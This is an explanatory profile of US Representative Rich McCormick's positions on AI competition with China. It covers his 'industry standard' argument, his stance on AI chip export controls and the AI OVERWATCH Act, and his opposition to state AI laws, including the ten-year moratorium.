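# Rich McCormick on US-China Competition in Artificial Intelligence

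## Who is Rich McCormick, and how does he describe the AI race with China?

Rich McCormick is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Georgia. He argues that the United States and China are in a race over whose artificial intelligence (AI) technology the rest of the world adopts. He served in the Marine Corps and the Navy and earned his medical degree at Morehouse School of Medicine, according to Ballotpedia's *Rich McCormick*, and he worked as an emergency physician. He lost a House race in 2020, according to Cook Political Report's *Georgia GA-07 House*. He entered the House in 2023 and has represented Georgia's 7th District since January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rep. McCormick (R-GA)* lists him as a member of the Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Science committees, chair of the Science Committee's Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight,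 and a former member of the House's bipartisan 2024 AI task force. He is easily confused with Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, another Republican who often speaks about AI and China.

McCormick won re-election on 3 November 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia House races bring familiar faces and new winners to Congress* (2026), but his party lost the House. PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reported that Democrats took at least 258 of the 435 seats. Because the majority party chooses committee chairs, he will probably lose his subcommittee chairmanship in January 2027. Bluestein's *A long-shot Democrat is gaining attention* (2026) reported that many Republicans think he is preparing to run for the Senate in 2028.

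McCormick gave his fullest account of the race with China in a talk on 3 November 2025 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, which published it as *Congressman Rich McCormick on Securing American AI Leadership* (2025). Hudson generated the transcript automatically and edited it lightly, so errors in it may not be his.

Much of the talk concerns AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Some American controls cover all of China, while others cover only particular buyers or uses and are easier to evade. For example, Gregory Allen, who studies AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies,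 told Congress that two Chinese firms bought American chipmaking tools after assuring that they would make only older kinds of chip, then sold the tools to SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker (Allen, in *DeepSeek*).

### The "industry standard"

McCormick's central idea is that buyers of technology stay with what they know. Chinese companies have subsidies and cheap raw materials, so they can sell for less than American ones. A customer who starts with the cheaper product learns how it works and keeps buying it, much as iPhone and Samsung Galaxy owners tend to stay with their brand. With enough such customers, the Chinese product becomes what McCormick calls the industry standard, meaning the technology that most of the world uses and so finds hard to leave. Chinese firms then use the money from those sales to improve, so in McCormick's view it doesn't matter that their product was worse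 at the start.

McCormick compares the loser of the race to Betamax, Sony's videocassette format, which had a reputation for a better picture but lost the market to VHS and died out. He fears that the United States will end up as "the beta". He concludes that American companies should sell their basic chips as widely as they can, which is why he opposed the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration rule of January 2025 that would have required licences for AI chip exports worldwide.

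McCormick's analogy seems to fit chips fairly well, and the lock-in he describes favours the Americans at present. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips on a platform called CUDA. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has a less mature rival platform called CANN. Allen testified that the lack of compatible software leaves many of the Huawei chips that customers have bought underused. He thought that even a strong Chinese AI company would probably need several years to move all its work from CUDA to CANN. He also warned that this lock-in could weaken if enough Chinese developers put their effort into CANN.

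Habit looks like a much weaker force for the AI models that run on the chips. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that an app from the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT in January 2025 as the most popular free app in Apple's store (Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*). People who already had a familiar American product tried the Chinese one within days. A standard is worth less to whoever controls it when users can leave so quickly, and McCormick's argument doesn't distinguish between chips and models.

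### What each country brings to the race

McCormick acknowledges that China has real strengths. One man sets the direction and the whole system follows. The state subsidises its companies and controls much of the world's supply of critical minerals. China has also built far more power generation, which data centres need in large amounts. McCormick puts the ratio at 50 Chinese nuclear reactors for each one the United States has tried to build in the past couple of decades.

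McCormick sees competition among American companies as an advantage over China. Hundreds of companies, probably thousands, are working on different parts and uses of AI, and customers decide which had the best idea. "They have the advantage of efficiency, we have the advantage of competition," he told the Hudson Institute audience. He also points to American wealth and the many talented foreigners who want to move to the United States. He thinks the main way to waste these advantages is to regulate and tax them away.

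McCormick therefore thinks the United States should not copy Chinese methods. He dislikes the federal government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, because a government that owns part of one company will protect it against smaller and more inventive rivals. He would rather help all firms equally, through a 21 percent corporate tax rate and a yearly deduction for research costs.

If low prices win customers, and customers' habits then decide the standard, Chinese subsidies are a powerful weapon and general tax relief may be a weak response. McCormick answers that governments are bad at choosing which companies to back, and that American goods cost too much largely because of American rules. His first point is a reason to expect China to waste a good deal of its money, but it doesn't show that China will waste enough to lose.

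### Taiwan, and the case against withdrawing

Most of the chips that the AI race depends on come from Taiwan. McCormick's host at Hudson, the former Taiwanese legislator Jason Hsu, put Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90 percent. McCormick replied that the remainder doesn't come from the United States either. He said Americans have the technology but lack the conditions for production, so they rely on Taiwan and South Korea. Allen testified that Nvidia's revenue would have grown faster in recent years if TSMC had been able to make more chips, which supports McCormick's point about dependence.

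McCormick wants Taiwan to become a "porcupine", an island so well armed that China would not try to take it. He disagrees with American officials who hesitate to send Taiwan their most advanced weapons for fear that the technology will reach China. He thinks those weapons would help protect TSMC's factories. He would also welcome the United States recognizing Taiwan as a nation, and he wants more chips made in the United States in case China takes the island.

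His position on Taiwan is part of a wider disagreement with isolationists, including some in his own party. He argues that if the United States withdraws, another power will take over its alliances and its access to minerals, and that a country with only its home market cannot set a world standard. He doesn't ask other countries to cut their ties with China, which he considers impossible even for Americans. On a trip to South Korea, Cambodia and Thailand in August 2025, he found governments wary of any American attempt to make them do so. But he rejects the international AI organisation proposed by China's leader, Xi Jinping, likening it to a second United Nations for technology, run to America's disadvantage.

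His historical example is China itself, which he says led the world in wealth and technology in the fifteenth century and then fell behind because it turned inward. The broad lesson is familiar, but historians reject his claim that China sailed around the world in about 1421, a century before Magellan's expedition.

### His figures

McCormick supported his account with four statistics and gave no source for any of them.

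McCormick said that China has 47 percent of AI developers. Hsu later said it has around 40 percent of AI researchers. Both numbers depend on who counts as a developer or researcher, and on whether the count covers people who work in China or people who trained there and may now work in California. McCormick didn't specify, so his figure is weak evidence.

He also said that China holds about 50 percent of AI patents. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, does rank China first in AI patents, but the share depends on whether one counts applications or granted patents, and he didn't say which he meant. Patents are an odd measure for McCormick to choose, because later in the same talk he praised Elon Musk for not caring about them, arguing that anyone who copies Musk is already behind him.

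McCormick's third figure was Chinese investment of around $38 billion in the previous year, and he said the United States was "nowhere close". This can only be true of government money, since Allen told Congress in April 2025 that American technology companies were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI data centres. McCormick may well have meant public spending, because he said elsewhere in the talk that the federal government hardly invests in AI and leaves the work to private firms. But a listener would have come away believing that China outspends the United States on AI, when the United States spends more once private money is included.

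Finally, he claimed that China and the United States each get less than one percent of their energy from solar panels. This is false for electricity, since solar supplies several percent of it in both countries. The claim is closer to the truth if "energy" includes all the fuel used in vehicles, furnaces and heating. But data centres run on electricity, so his figure understates how useful solar power is to the AI industry.

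### DeepSeek and the hearing of April 2025

On 20 January 2025, nine months before the Hudson talk, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in visible steps before it answers. R1 performed about as well as leading American models, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. A week later, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value, including $589 billion from Nvidia, and Thierer noted that some market watchers blamed R1.

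The low cost caused as much alarm as the quality. DeepSeek had reported that it trained V3, an earlier model, with 2.788 million hours of chip time, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million, while American companies were spending hundreds of millions. Allen explained that the comparison is misleading because the $5.6 million covers only the final training run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it, the later fine-tuning and the cost of serving users. He cited an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

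The export controls of October 2022 applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its best chips without reducing their processing power, and could then legally sell the altered versions to China. The Biden administration took a year to close this loophole. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on the H800, one of these altered chips. Allen found good technical reasons to believe that a model like V3 could be trained on H800s, but he also described large networks that smuggle banned chips.

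DeepSeek is a difficult case for McCormick's theory. He wants Chinese firms to be customers of the American standard, but DeepSeek was one and used American chips to build a rival to American models.

Congress first reacted to DeepSeek with both worry and doubt. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Others worried more about security. In April 2025, the House's committee on China accused DeepSeek of covertly passing American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party and shaping its answers to suit party propaganda (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025)).

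On 8 April 2025 the Science Committee's research subcommittee heard four expert witnesses on DeepSeek. They broadly agreed that China was catching up but disagreed about how to respond. Thierer argued that export controls would not contain Chinese AI and that the United States had to out-innovate China. Allen thought the controls were working, but that they would have done far more if officials had designed them better and tightened them sooner. He judged that DeepSeek's January models matched the best American models of the previous summer, about half a year earlier. He worried less about DeepSeek than about China learning to mass-produce its own AI chips. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research group on innovation policy, also saw hardware as the key American advantage. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, asked for public funding for basic research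 and more openness about how AI systems work.

At the hearing, McCormick asked a question central to his own argument, which was whether China inherently lags behind if it is copying American AI. Thierer answered that Americans should not take their lead for granted, and pointed to China's own advances in robotics and batteries (R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*). McCormick also asked about the roles of private industry and government, and Stoyanovich warned him against relying too heavily on private companies for strategic innovation, according to Nimitz Tech's hearing summary (2025). Neither account records an opinion from him on DeepSeek itself.

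Thierer's answer seems not to have changed McCormick's mind. At Hudson seven months later, he repeated that whoever copies is behind, and said the Soviet Union fell behind in microchips once it began copying American ones. The witnesses in April had cautioned against this inference. Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) summarises their testimony that Chinese firms may build on American work but are also making real breakthroughs of their own. Allen said that some of DeepSeek's savings in computing came from tricks American companies already knew and had kept to themselves, while others came from new ones.

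### Are Chinese products still worse?

McCormick told the Hudson audience several times that the Chinese product is "not as good". That is still true of the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. But the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own machines, are now Chinese.

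These models are also winning customers in the way he predicted. In April 2026 two House committees opened an investigation into the growing use of low-cost Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). The announcement also cites concern that Chinese companies use unauthorised distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If that accounts for much of their progress, McCormick is right that they depend on American work and will struggle to take the lead. But by his own theory they don't need to lead, because a model a few months behind the best, at a much lower price, is the kind of product he expects to become the standard.

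## Which AI chips would he sell abroad, and which would he withhold?

McCormick wants American companies to sell AI chips to almost every country, and he wants to keep technology with military uses away from China. He has been much less clear about which AI chips China should be able to buy. He has supported several measures against Chinese evasion of export controls, but in January 2026 he was one of two members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to vote against a bill that would tighten those controls.

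### His bills against evasion

The export controls of October 2022 still let Chinese companies rent time on banned chips over the internet, because the chips stayed outside China. In July 2023 McCormick joined the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrats Jeff Jackson and Jasmine Crockett in co-sponsoring the CLOUD AI Act, which would have closed this loophole. He said the United States could not let China endanger America's future by "abusing our technology" (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2023).

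The CLOUD AI Act never became law. Lawler tried again with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate access to controlled chips through the cloud, according to the Office of Rep. Lawler. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists McCormick among the yeas. (Senator Dave McCormick is backing similar language in this year's defence bill.)

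In 2025 McCormick introduced H.R. 1486, the Economic Espionage Prevention Act. It would authorise sanctions on foreign entities that violate American export controls, steal American intellectual property or support Russia's military. He described the bill in *Don't let AI slip away*, a Washington Examiner op-ed of 12 May 2025. By then the House had passed it and sent it to the Senate.

All of these bills are meant to make existing chip controls harder to evade, without changing which chips are controlled.

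### What was wrong with the diffusion rule?

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office, covered chips above a set level of processing performance. How easily an American company could get a licence to export them would have depended on which of three tiers the buyer's country was in:

- **Tier 1:** 18 countries, mostly close allies, could buy large numbers of chips if they met security conditions.
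- **Tier 2:** Most other countries faced a cap, equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. Data centre operators with good enough security could apply to exceed it.
- **Tier 3:** China, Russia and other adversaries, which earlier rules already restricted, could buy almost none.

The main aim was to stop China from getting the chips through other countries. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

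On 30 April 2025, McCormick and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule or change it fundamentally. Their letter objected first to the rule's reach (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2025). Tier 2 included more than 150 countries, some of them members of NATO or the European Union. This seems to be their best point, since it is hard to see why the United States should limit chip sales to allies it has promised to defend. But they were wrong to say that the rule applied regardless of how many chips a customer wanted, because it exempted orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year for each buyer.

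They also warned that countries without enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones, as many had turned to Chinese equipment for 5G mobile networks. This applies McCormick's "industry standard" argument to a particular rule. The comparison with 5G is weak in the short run. Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to sell, and no American company made a full range of rival products. In AI chips, American companies lead, and China can't make enough for its own companies. Figures in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), by former State Department lawyer Joe Khawam, imply that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 450,000 Nvidia H200 chips in 2026. Those factories would struggle to supply 150 other countries as well. The warning will carry more weight if Chinese production grows.

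Finally, McCormick and Franklin argued that lost sales would leave American chipmakers with less money to develop their next chips. Their argument depends on whether the companies could have sold the same chips elsewhere. Gregory Allen testified that TSMC's capacity was limiting Nvidia's growth, which suggests that they often could have, at least in 2025.

The letter endorsed the goal of keeping AI chips out of China and offered help with a "more targeted" approach. It didn't describe one.

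### Did his letter end the rule?

At Hudson, McCormick said that his letter to Lutnick, rather than lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, had "made all the difference". Moments later he called the result a group effort and credited President Trump and several business leaders, including Huang.

The second account is much easier to believe. The timing fits the first, since about a week after the letter the administration let it be known that it would drop the rule, and the Commerce Department formally announced this on 13 May. But the compliance deadline was 15 May, so a decision was due then anyway. Seven Republican senators had already written to Lutnick in April, also warning that buyers in the second tier would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes (Office of Sen. Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Nvidia had publicly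 attacked the rule since January, and TechRound reported that the reversal followed months of lobbying. McCormick's letter may have helped, but only his own word suggests that it was decisive.

The diffusion rule was also further from being repealed than he implied. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined Commerce's announcement about the rule in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May. Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule and had said it would repeal it. A year later, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and GAO knew of no formal step Commerce had taken to repeal or replace it.

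GAO also concluded that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury reads this to mean that the diffusion rule still legally applies to exporters. GAO cannot make Commerce enforce the diffusion rule, so the decision probably changed little in practice.

Commerce had promised a replacement. It drafted a rule requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, then withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official called the draft preliminary, but a Republican administration had still been considering worldwide licensing, one of the things McCormick had objected to.

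### His vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act

The diffusion rule mostly concerned sales to the rest of the world. The AI OVERWATCH Act concerns sales to China and other adversaries.

The Trump administration had been loosening its policy on China. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip there in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later. In December it said it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 percent. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the OVERWATCH Act that month. Khawam explains how the version that reached the committee would have treated each chip:

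| Nvidia chip | US policy on sales to China, early 2026 | Under the committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Allowed | Probably below the limit on processing power, but perhaps above the limit on memory speed |
| H200 | Case by case | Congress gets 30 days' notice of each licence and can vote to block it |
| Blackwell | Not allowed | Banned by law for at least two years |

Congress would rarely block an H200 sale, because the president could veto its resolution. Khawam notes that Congress has had the same power over arms sales for 50 years and has never stopped one this way, despite about 300 attempts. Other parts of the bill would have had more effect. It would have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. It would also have banned new chips designed to fall just under the top limit, as Nvidia's had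 been under earlier limits.

On 21 January 2026 the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. McCormick and Andy Barr of Kentucky voted no, and Darrell Issa of California voted present. Neither McCormick nor Barr explained his vote at the meeting, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a social media post that said it would handicap Trump in dealing with China. Mast replied that the administration had given technical advice on the amended text, so Sacks may not have spoken for the whole administration. Issa told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator" and worried that its reviews would delay chip production. McCormick seems likely to agree with Issa, but he didn't say so.

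The best clue to McCormick's thinking comes from Hudson, where he criticised his friend Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, for proposing "the Diffusion Act 2.0". He apparently meant Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it as part of the previous year's defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. McCormick's nickname is misleading because the diffusion rule would have limited sales to countries like Poland and Israel, while Khawam describes the GAIN AI Act as a limit on sales to adversaries. Someone could easily oppose the diffusion rule and support the GAIN AI Act.

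The OVERWATCH Act would even have done some of what McCormick asked Lutnick for. It would have exempted trusted American cloud companies from some licensing when they installed chips in friendly countries, to give those countries less reason to buy Chinese chips.

### Where the bill stands now

Banks got the OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That version also includes two related bills. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

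On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three to the final defence bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The ban on Blackwell chips would now last at least 18 months, and Congress would still get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

If these measures stay in the defence bill, McCormick will find it harder to vote against them, because he would have to oppose the whole bill. He sits on the Armed Services Committee, and Congress has passed the bill every year for more than half a century.

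He doesn't seem to object to all new chip controls. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act 42 to 0 in March. He therefore either voted for it or didn't vote.

### What is a "basic" chip?

McCormick told the Hudson audience that the United States should sell its "basic" chips and protect its best technology, meaning whatever matters for weapons and cybersecurity. He didn't say whether the H20, the H200 or Blackwell counted as basic.

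The distinction is hard to apply to AI chips, because the same chip can run a shopping assistant or help plan a cyberattack. McCormick says the diffusion rule kept Americans from selling "basic" chips, but the rule covered advanced chips for data centres, including Nvidia's best. So he seems to consider even those basic, at least when the buyer is a friendly country.

His 2023 CLOUD AI Act suggests a stricter line for China. Its premise was that the chips banned in 2022 were too useful to the Chinese military for China even to rent them. Those chips included Nvidia's H100, and the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. By that reasoning, China should get neither the H200 nor Blackwell. Only the H20, which has much less processing power than either, could plausibly count as basic.

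Jason Hsu asked McCormick at Hudson whether he wanted China "hooked" on American technology or shut out of it. He answered by talking about his letter to Lutnick, which was about selling to everyone else. He then said that if the Chinese did not rely on American technology at all, they would come to dominate. This suggests he leans towards selling to China, and his no vote in January fits that. But he could also have voted no because he trusted Trump to decide. Trump's policy at the time was to sell the H200 and withhold Blackwell.

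His argument for selling to third countries doesn't apply as easily to China. If Thailand can't buy chips from Nvidia, it may buy them from Huawei instead. The Chinese government, however, already wants Huawei to succeed.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Sacks made the fullest case for selling, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export controls to leave the Chinese market to Huawei and its domestic rivals. Some conservatives outside the government also oppose the new restrictions. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should leave the restrictions out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry.

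Mast thinks AI chips are closer to weapons than to ordinary goods. He said Nvidia wanted to sell millions of them to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's committee on China, co-sponsored Mast's bill. At a hearing in December 2026, Banks accused Huang of spending $5 million to lobby against Banks's own bill. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China.

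The evidence Khawam collected mostly supports Mast. Chinese companies have asked for millions of American chips, but the Chinese government has been careful not to let them become dependent. It told companies not to buy the H20, made them pause orders for the H200, and then reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips alongside any American ones. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, said the purpose of importing chips was to catch up. This is a serious problem for the idea of making China dependent on American chips.

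There is also good reason to think that more chips would speed up China's AI development. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist said a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world in AI within five years, mainly because of a shortage of computing power. The Commerce Department's rule that month would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Khawam judged that these chips would be enough to train models as good as the best American ones at the time.

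Large legal sales may not happen anyway. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter.

### Chips that reach China through other countries

American chips sold to third countries may not stay there, so those sales could also supply China. McCormick acknowledged this difficulty at Hudson when he asked how the United States could share technology with its friends and still keep it from China.

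At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into whether companies illegally rerouted chips, and that Commerce has restricted seven Asian firms. The diffusion rule was a clumsy answer to smuggling because it limited honest buyers in more than 150 countries to catch a few dishonest ones. The sanctions in McCormick's H.R. 1486 could punish smugglers, but only after they were caught. Location tracking under the Chip Security Act looks closer to the targeted approach that he and Franklin asked for, because it would help officials find diverted chips without limiting how many a friendly country can buy.

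## Why does he think regulation could cost the United States its lead?

McCormick's objection to the AI diffusion rule reflects a wider worry that the United States could lose the race with China by over-regulating its own companies. He argues that if every state writes its own AI law, companies will bear the cost of learning and following fifty sets of rules. He also argues that a country that slows its own industry loses the market to a rival with lower standards. These arguments support different policies, because a single strict federal law would remove the cost of varying state rules but still slow American companies down.

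### Fifty sets of rules

McCormick made the cost argument most fully on 21 May 2025, at an event held by the publisher GovExec. He said a company that builds something good in one state and then tries to sell it in others will face different rules in each and end up in "regulatory purgatory". He wanted "mom-and-pop shops" to have an equal chance of growing into billion-dollar businesses, according to Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (2025). Two months later he said fifty sets of rules would force a technology company to keep a whole department just to navigate them.

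The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Learning a law costs about the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million, so the burden is heaviest on small firms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same point at a House hearing in January 2026, saying that a patchwork of laws favours "deep-pocketed" Big Tech companies, according to the transcript published by Lima-Strong (2026). But McCormick named no company harmed by state AI laws and gave no estimate of the cost. States can also spare small firms. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

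His more concrete examples of costly regulation come from construction. He told the Hudson Institute audience that repaving less than a mile of road in his district cost $750,000 and came with an 18-month delay, whereas the Empire State Building took about 13 months to build. These examples are poor evidence about rules for AI models but better evidence about data centres and power stations, which companies also need to stay ahead. McCormick (2026) argued in a Washington Times op-ed that America has the talent to lead in AI but lacks "a system that can execute", and his case is probably strongest on construction. Kratsios told the House that most of the remaining obstacles to such building come from state and local rules. But those rules mostly cover land, water and power, so a ban on state AI laws would probably leave them in place.

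### The warning from Europe

McCormick says Europe has regulated itself "into oblivion." He compares restricting AI to restricting offshore oil. When the United States refuses to allow a well, he argues, another country drills instead, takes the profit and does more damage to the environment. He expects China to take over in the same way if the United States restricts AI. Thierer made a similar case to another House subcommittee, warning that European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates were both constraining American developers.

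McCormick supported the comparison by saying that Europe has a larger economy than China but a declining population and bad energy policies. He didn't name any European AI rule or any company that had suffered from one. Europe has few leading AI companies, but the European Union's AI Act can't explain most of that gap, because Europe had fallen behind the United States in computing and the internet long before the act's first provisions began to apply in February 2025. Jakob Hensing, a German researcher in the audience, reminded McCormick that chipmakers everywhere rely on machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

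Europe also complicates his cost argument. The AI Act gives 27 countries largely the same rules, and McCormick wants similar uniformity for the fifty states. If Europe is still failing because its rules are too strict, replacing state laws with a national one will help only if the national law is light.

China doesn't quite fit his picture of a rival with lower standards either. Since 2023 its government has required companies to register chatbots with regulators before offering them to the public, and to keep their answers within political limits. Chinese developers have still come within months of the American leaders. Those rules mainly concern speech, so this progress doesn't prove that safety rules would be harmless, but it suggests that the kind of rule matters a great deal. A law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data would take them far less time to follow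 than one that requires a licence for each model, and McCormick rarely distinguishes between the two kinds of law.

### Georgia's Senate Bill 37

In February 2025 McCormick apparently applied his view to a bill that didn't regulate companies. A Georgia Senate committee considered Senate Bill 37, the AI Accountability Act, on 26 February. The committee's chairman, the Republican Brandon Beach, said McCormick had called "asking us not to do anything on AI" because Congress would handle it. Beach said McCormick was worried about competition with China and about each state doing something different. The committee didn't vote that day, according to Route Fifty's *Federal lawmaker raises concerns over a proposed AI bill in Georgia*, which republished a story by the Georgia Recorder (2025).

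The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 37* would have required every state agency, county, city and school system to publish by the end of 2026 a plan for its use of AI. Each plan would have covered the systems' purpose, steps to prevent bias, protection of private data and human oversight. A new 12-member board would have written model plans and made yearly recommendations. The bill put no duties on AI companies, so it could hardly have added much paperwork for small developers or delayed American products.

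Its Republican sponsor, John Albers, said much the same. He told the Georgia Recorder that he hadn't heard from McCormick and that the bill had "nothing to do with anything the federal government could do". He said he would welcome action by Congress on national AI issues but doubted it would ever come.

It isn't clear how much McCormick's call mattered. Beach's account is the only evidence of the call, and McCormick's office didn't respond to the Recorder's questions. Beach denied that the call would decide the bill's fate and promised another hearing. He and another Republican, Frank Ginn, also disliked creating a new state board, since the Senate had just passed a bill to cut red tape. The Georgia State Senate's *2026 Composite Status* (2026) shows that the committee had not approved the bill by 27 March 2026, fourteen months after receiving it. The bill died when the legislature's two-year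 session ended in early April.

At Hudson in November 2025, McCormick said that Georgia had "just staved off state regulation", without saying which bill he meant. But in May 2026 Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, signed Senate Bill 540, which regulates AI companies directly. The law bans AI systems from sexually explicit conversations and simulated romance with minors, and makes platforms direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to the Georgia State Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540 to Protect Children* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the debate had focused partly on a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after forming an intense bond with an AI companion. Georgia had dropped another bill that would have placed no requirements on AI companies. McCormick has made no known public statement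 on the new law.

### The ten-year moratorium

Three months after the Georgia hearing, House Republicans put a moratorium into the 2025 budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. McCormick defended the moratorium on the evening of 21 May and voted for the bill when the House passed it the next morning.

More than 140 consumer protection groups had asked House leaders to reject the moratorium. They wrote that AI systems were already causing well-documented harm, and that many state laws aimed to prevent discrimination by algorithms and give injured people some recourse. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought the moratorium would block laws such as Colorado's, which targeted high-risk AI systems. He found it harder to predict how the moratorium would affect states' rules for their own agencies, the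 subject of Georgia's Senate Bill 37.

The moratorium's main weakness was that it did not replace state rules with federal ones. McCormick was optimistic that Congress would write them later. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the House AI task force, has since called the moratorium "very misunderstood" and said that the federal government needs to "go first", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). But ten years is a long time for a temporary measure, and Congress would have felt less pressure to act while states could not regulate AI.

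In late June, 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, asking Congress to let states remain "laboratories of democracy". The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to crypto.news. In July, McCormick was asked whether he would keep pushing for it and answered "100%", Route Fifty reported in *Congress’ AI moratorium isn’t dead yet, Rep. McCormick says*.

### Preemption since the moratorium

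Republicans have kept trying to override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. McCormick has been less visible in these efforts than his July pledge suggested. In September 2025 Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced a bill for a five-year moratorium. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5388* (2026) still listed no cosponsors the following spring, so McCormick hadn't signed on.

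Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers circulated new preemption language in November 2025. That month President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", but Congress didn't pass one. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

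At the January 2026 hearing, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, called the order unconstitutional. McCormick didn't mention the order. He used his five minutes to ask about Chinese students, criticise the GAIN AI Act and say he was glad that China could now buy American chips, endorsing those sales more plainly than he had at Hudson.

Three proposals followed in 2026:

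- **March:** The White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability without creating a new federal regulator. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could doom the effort.
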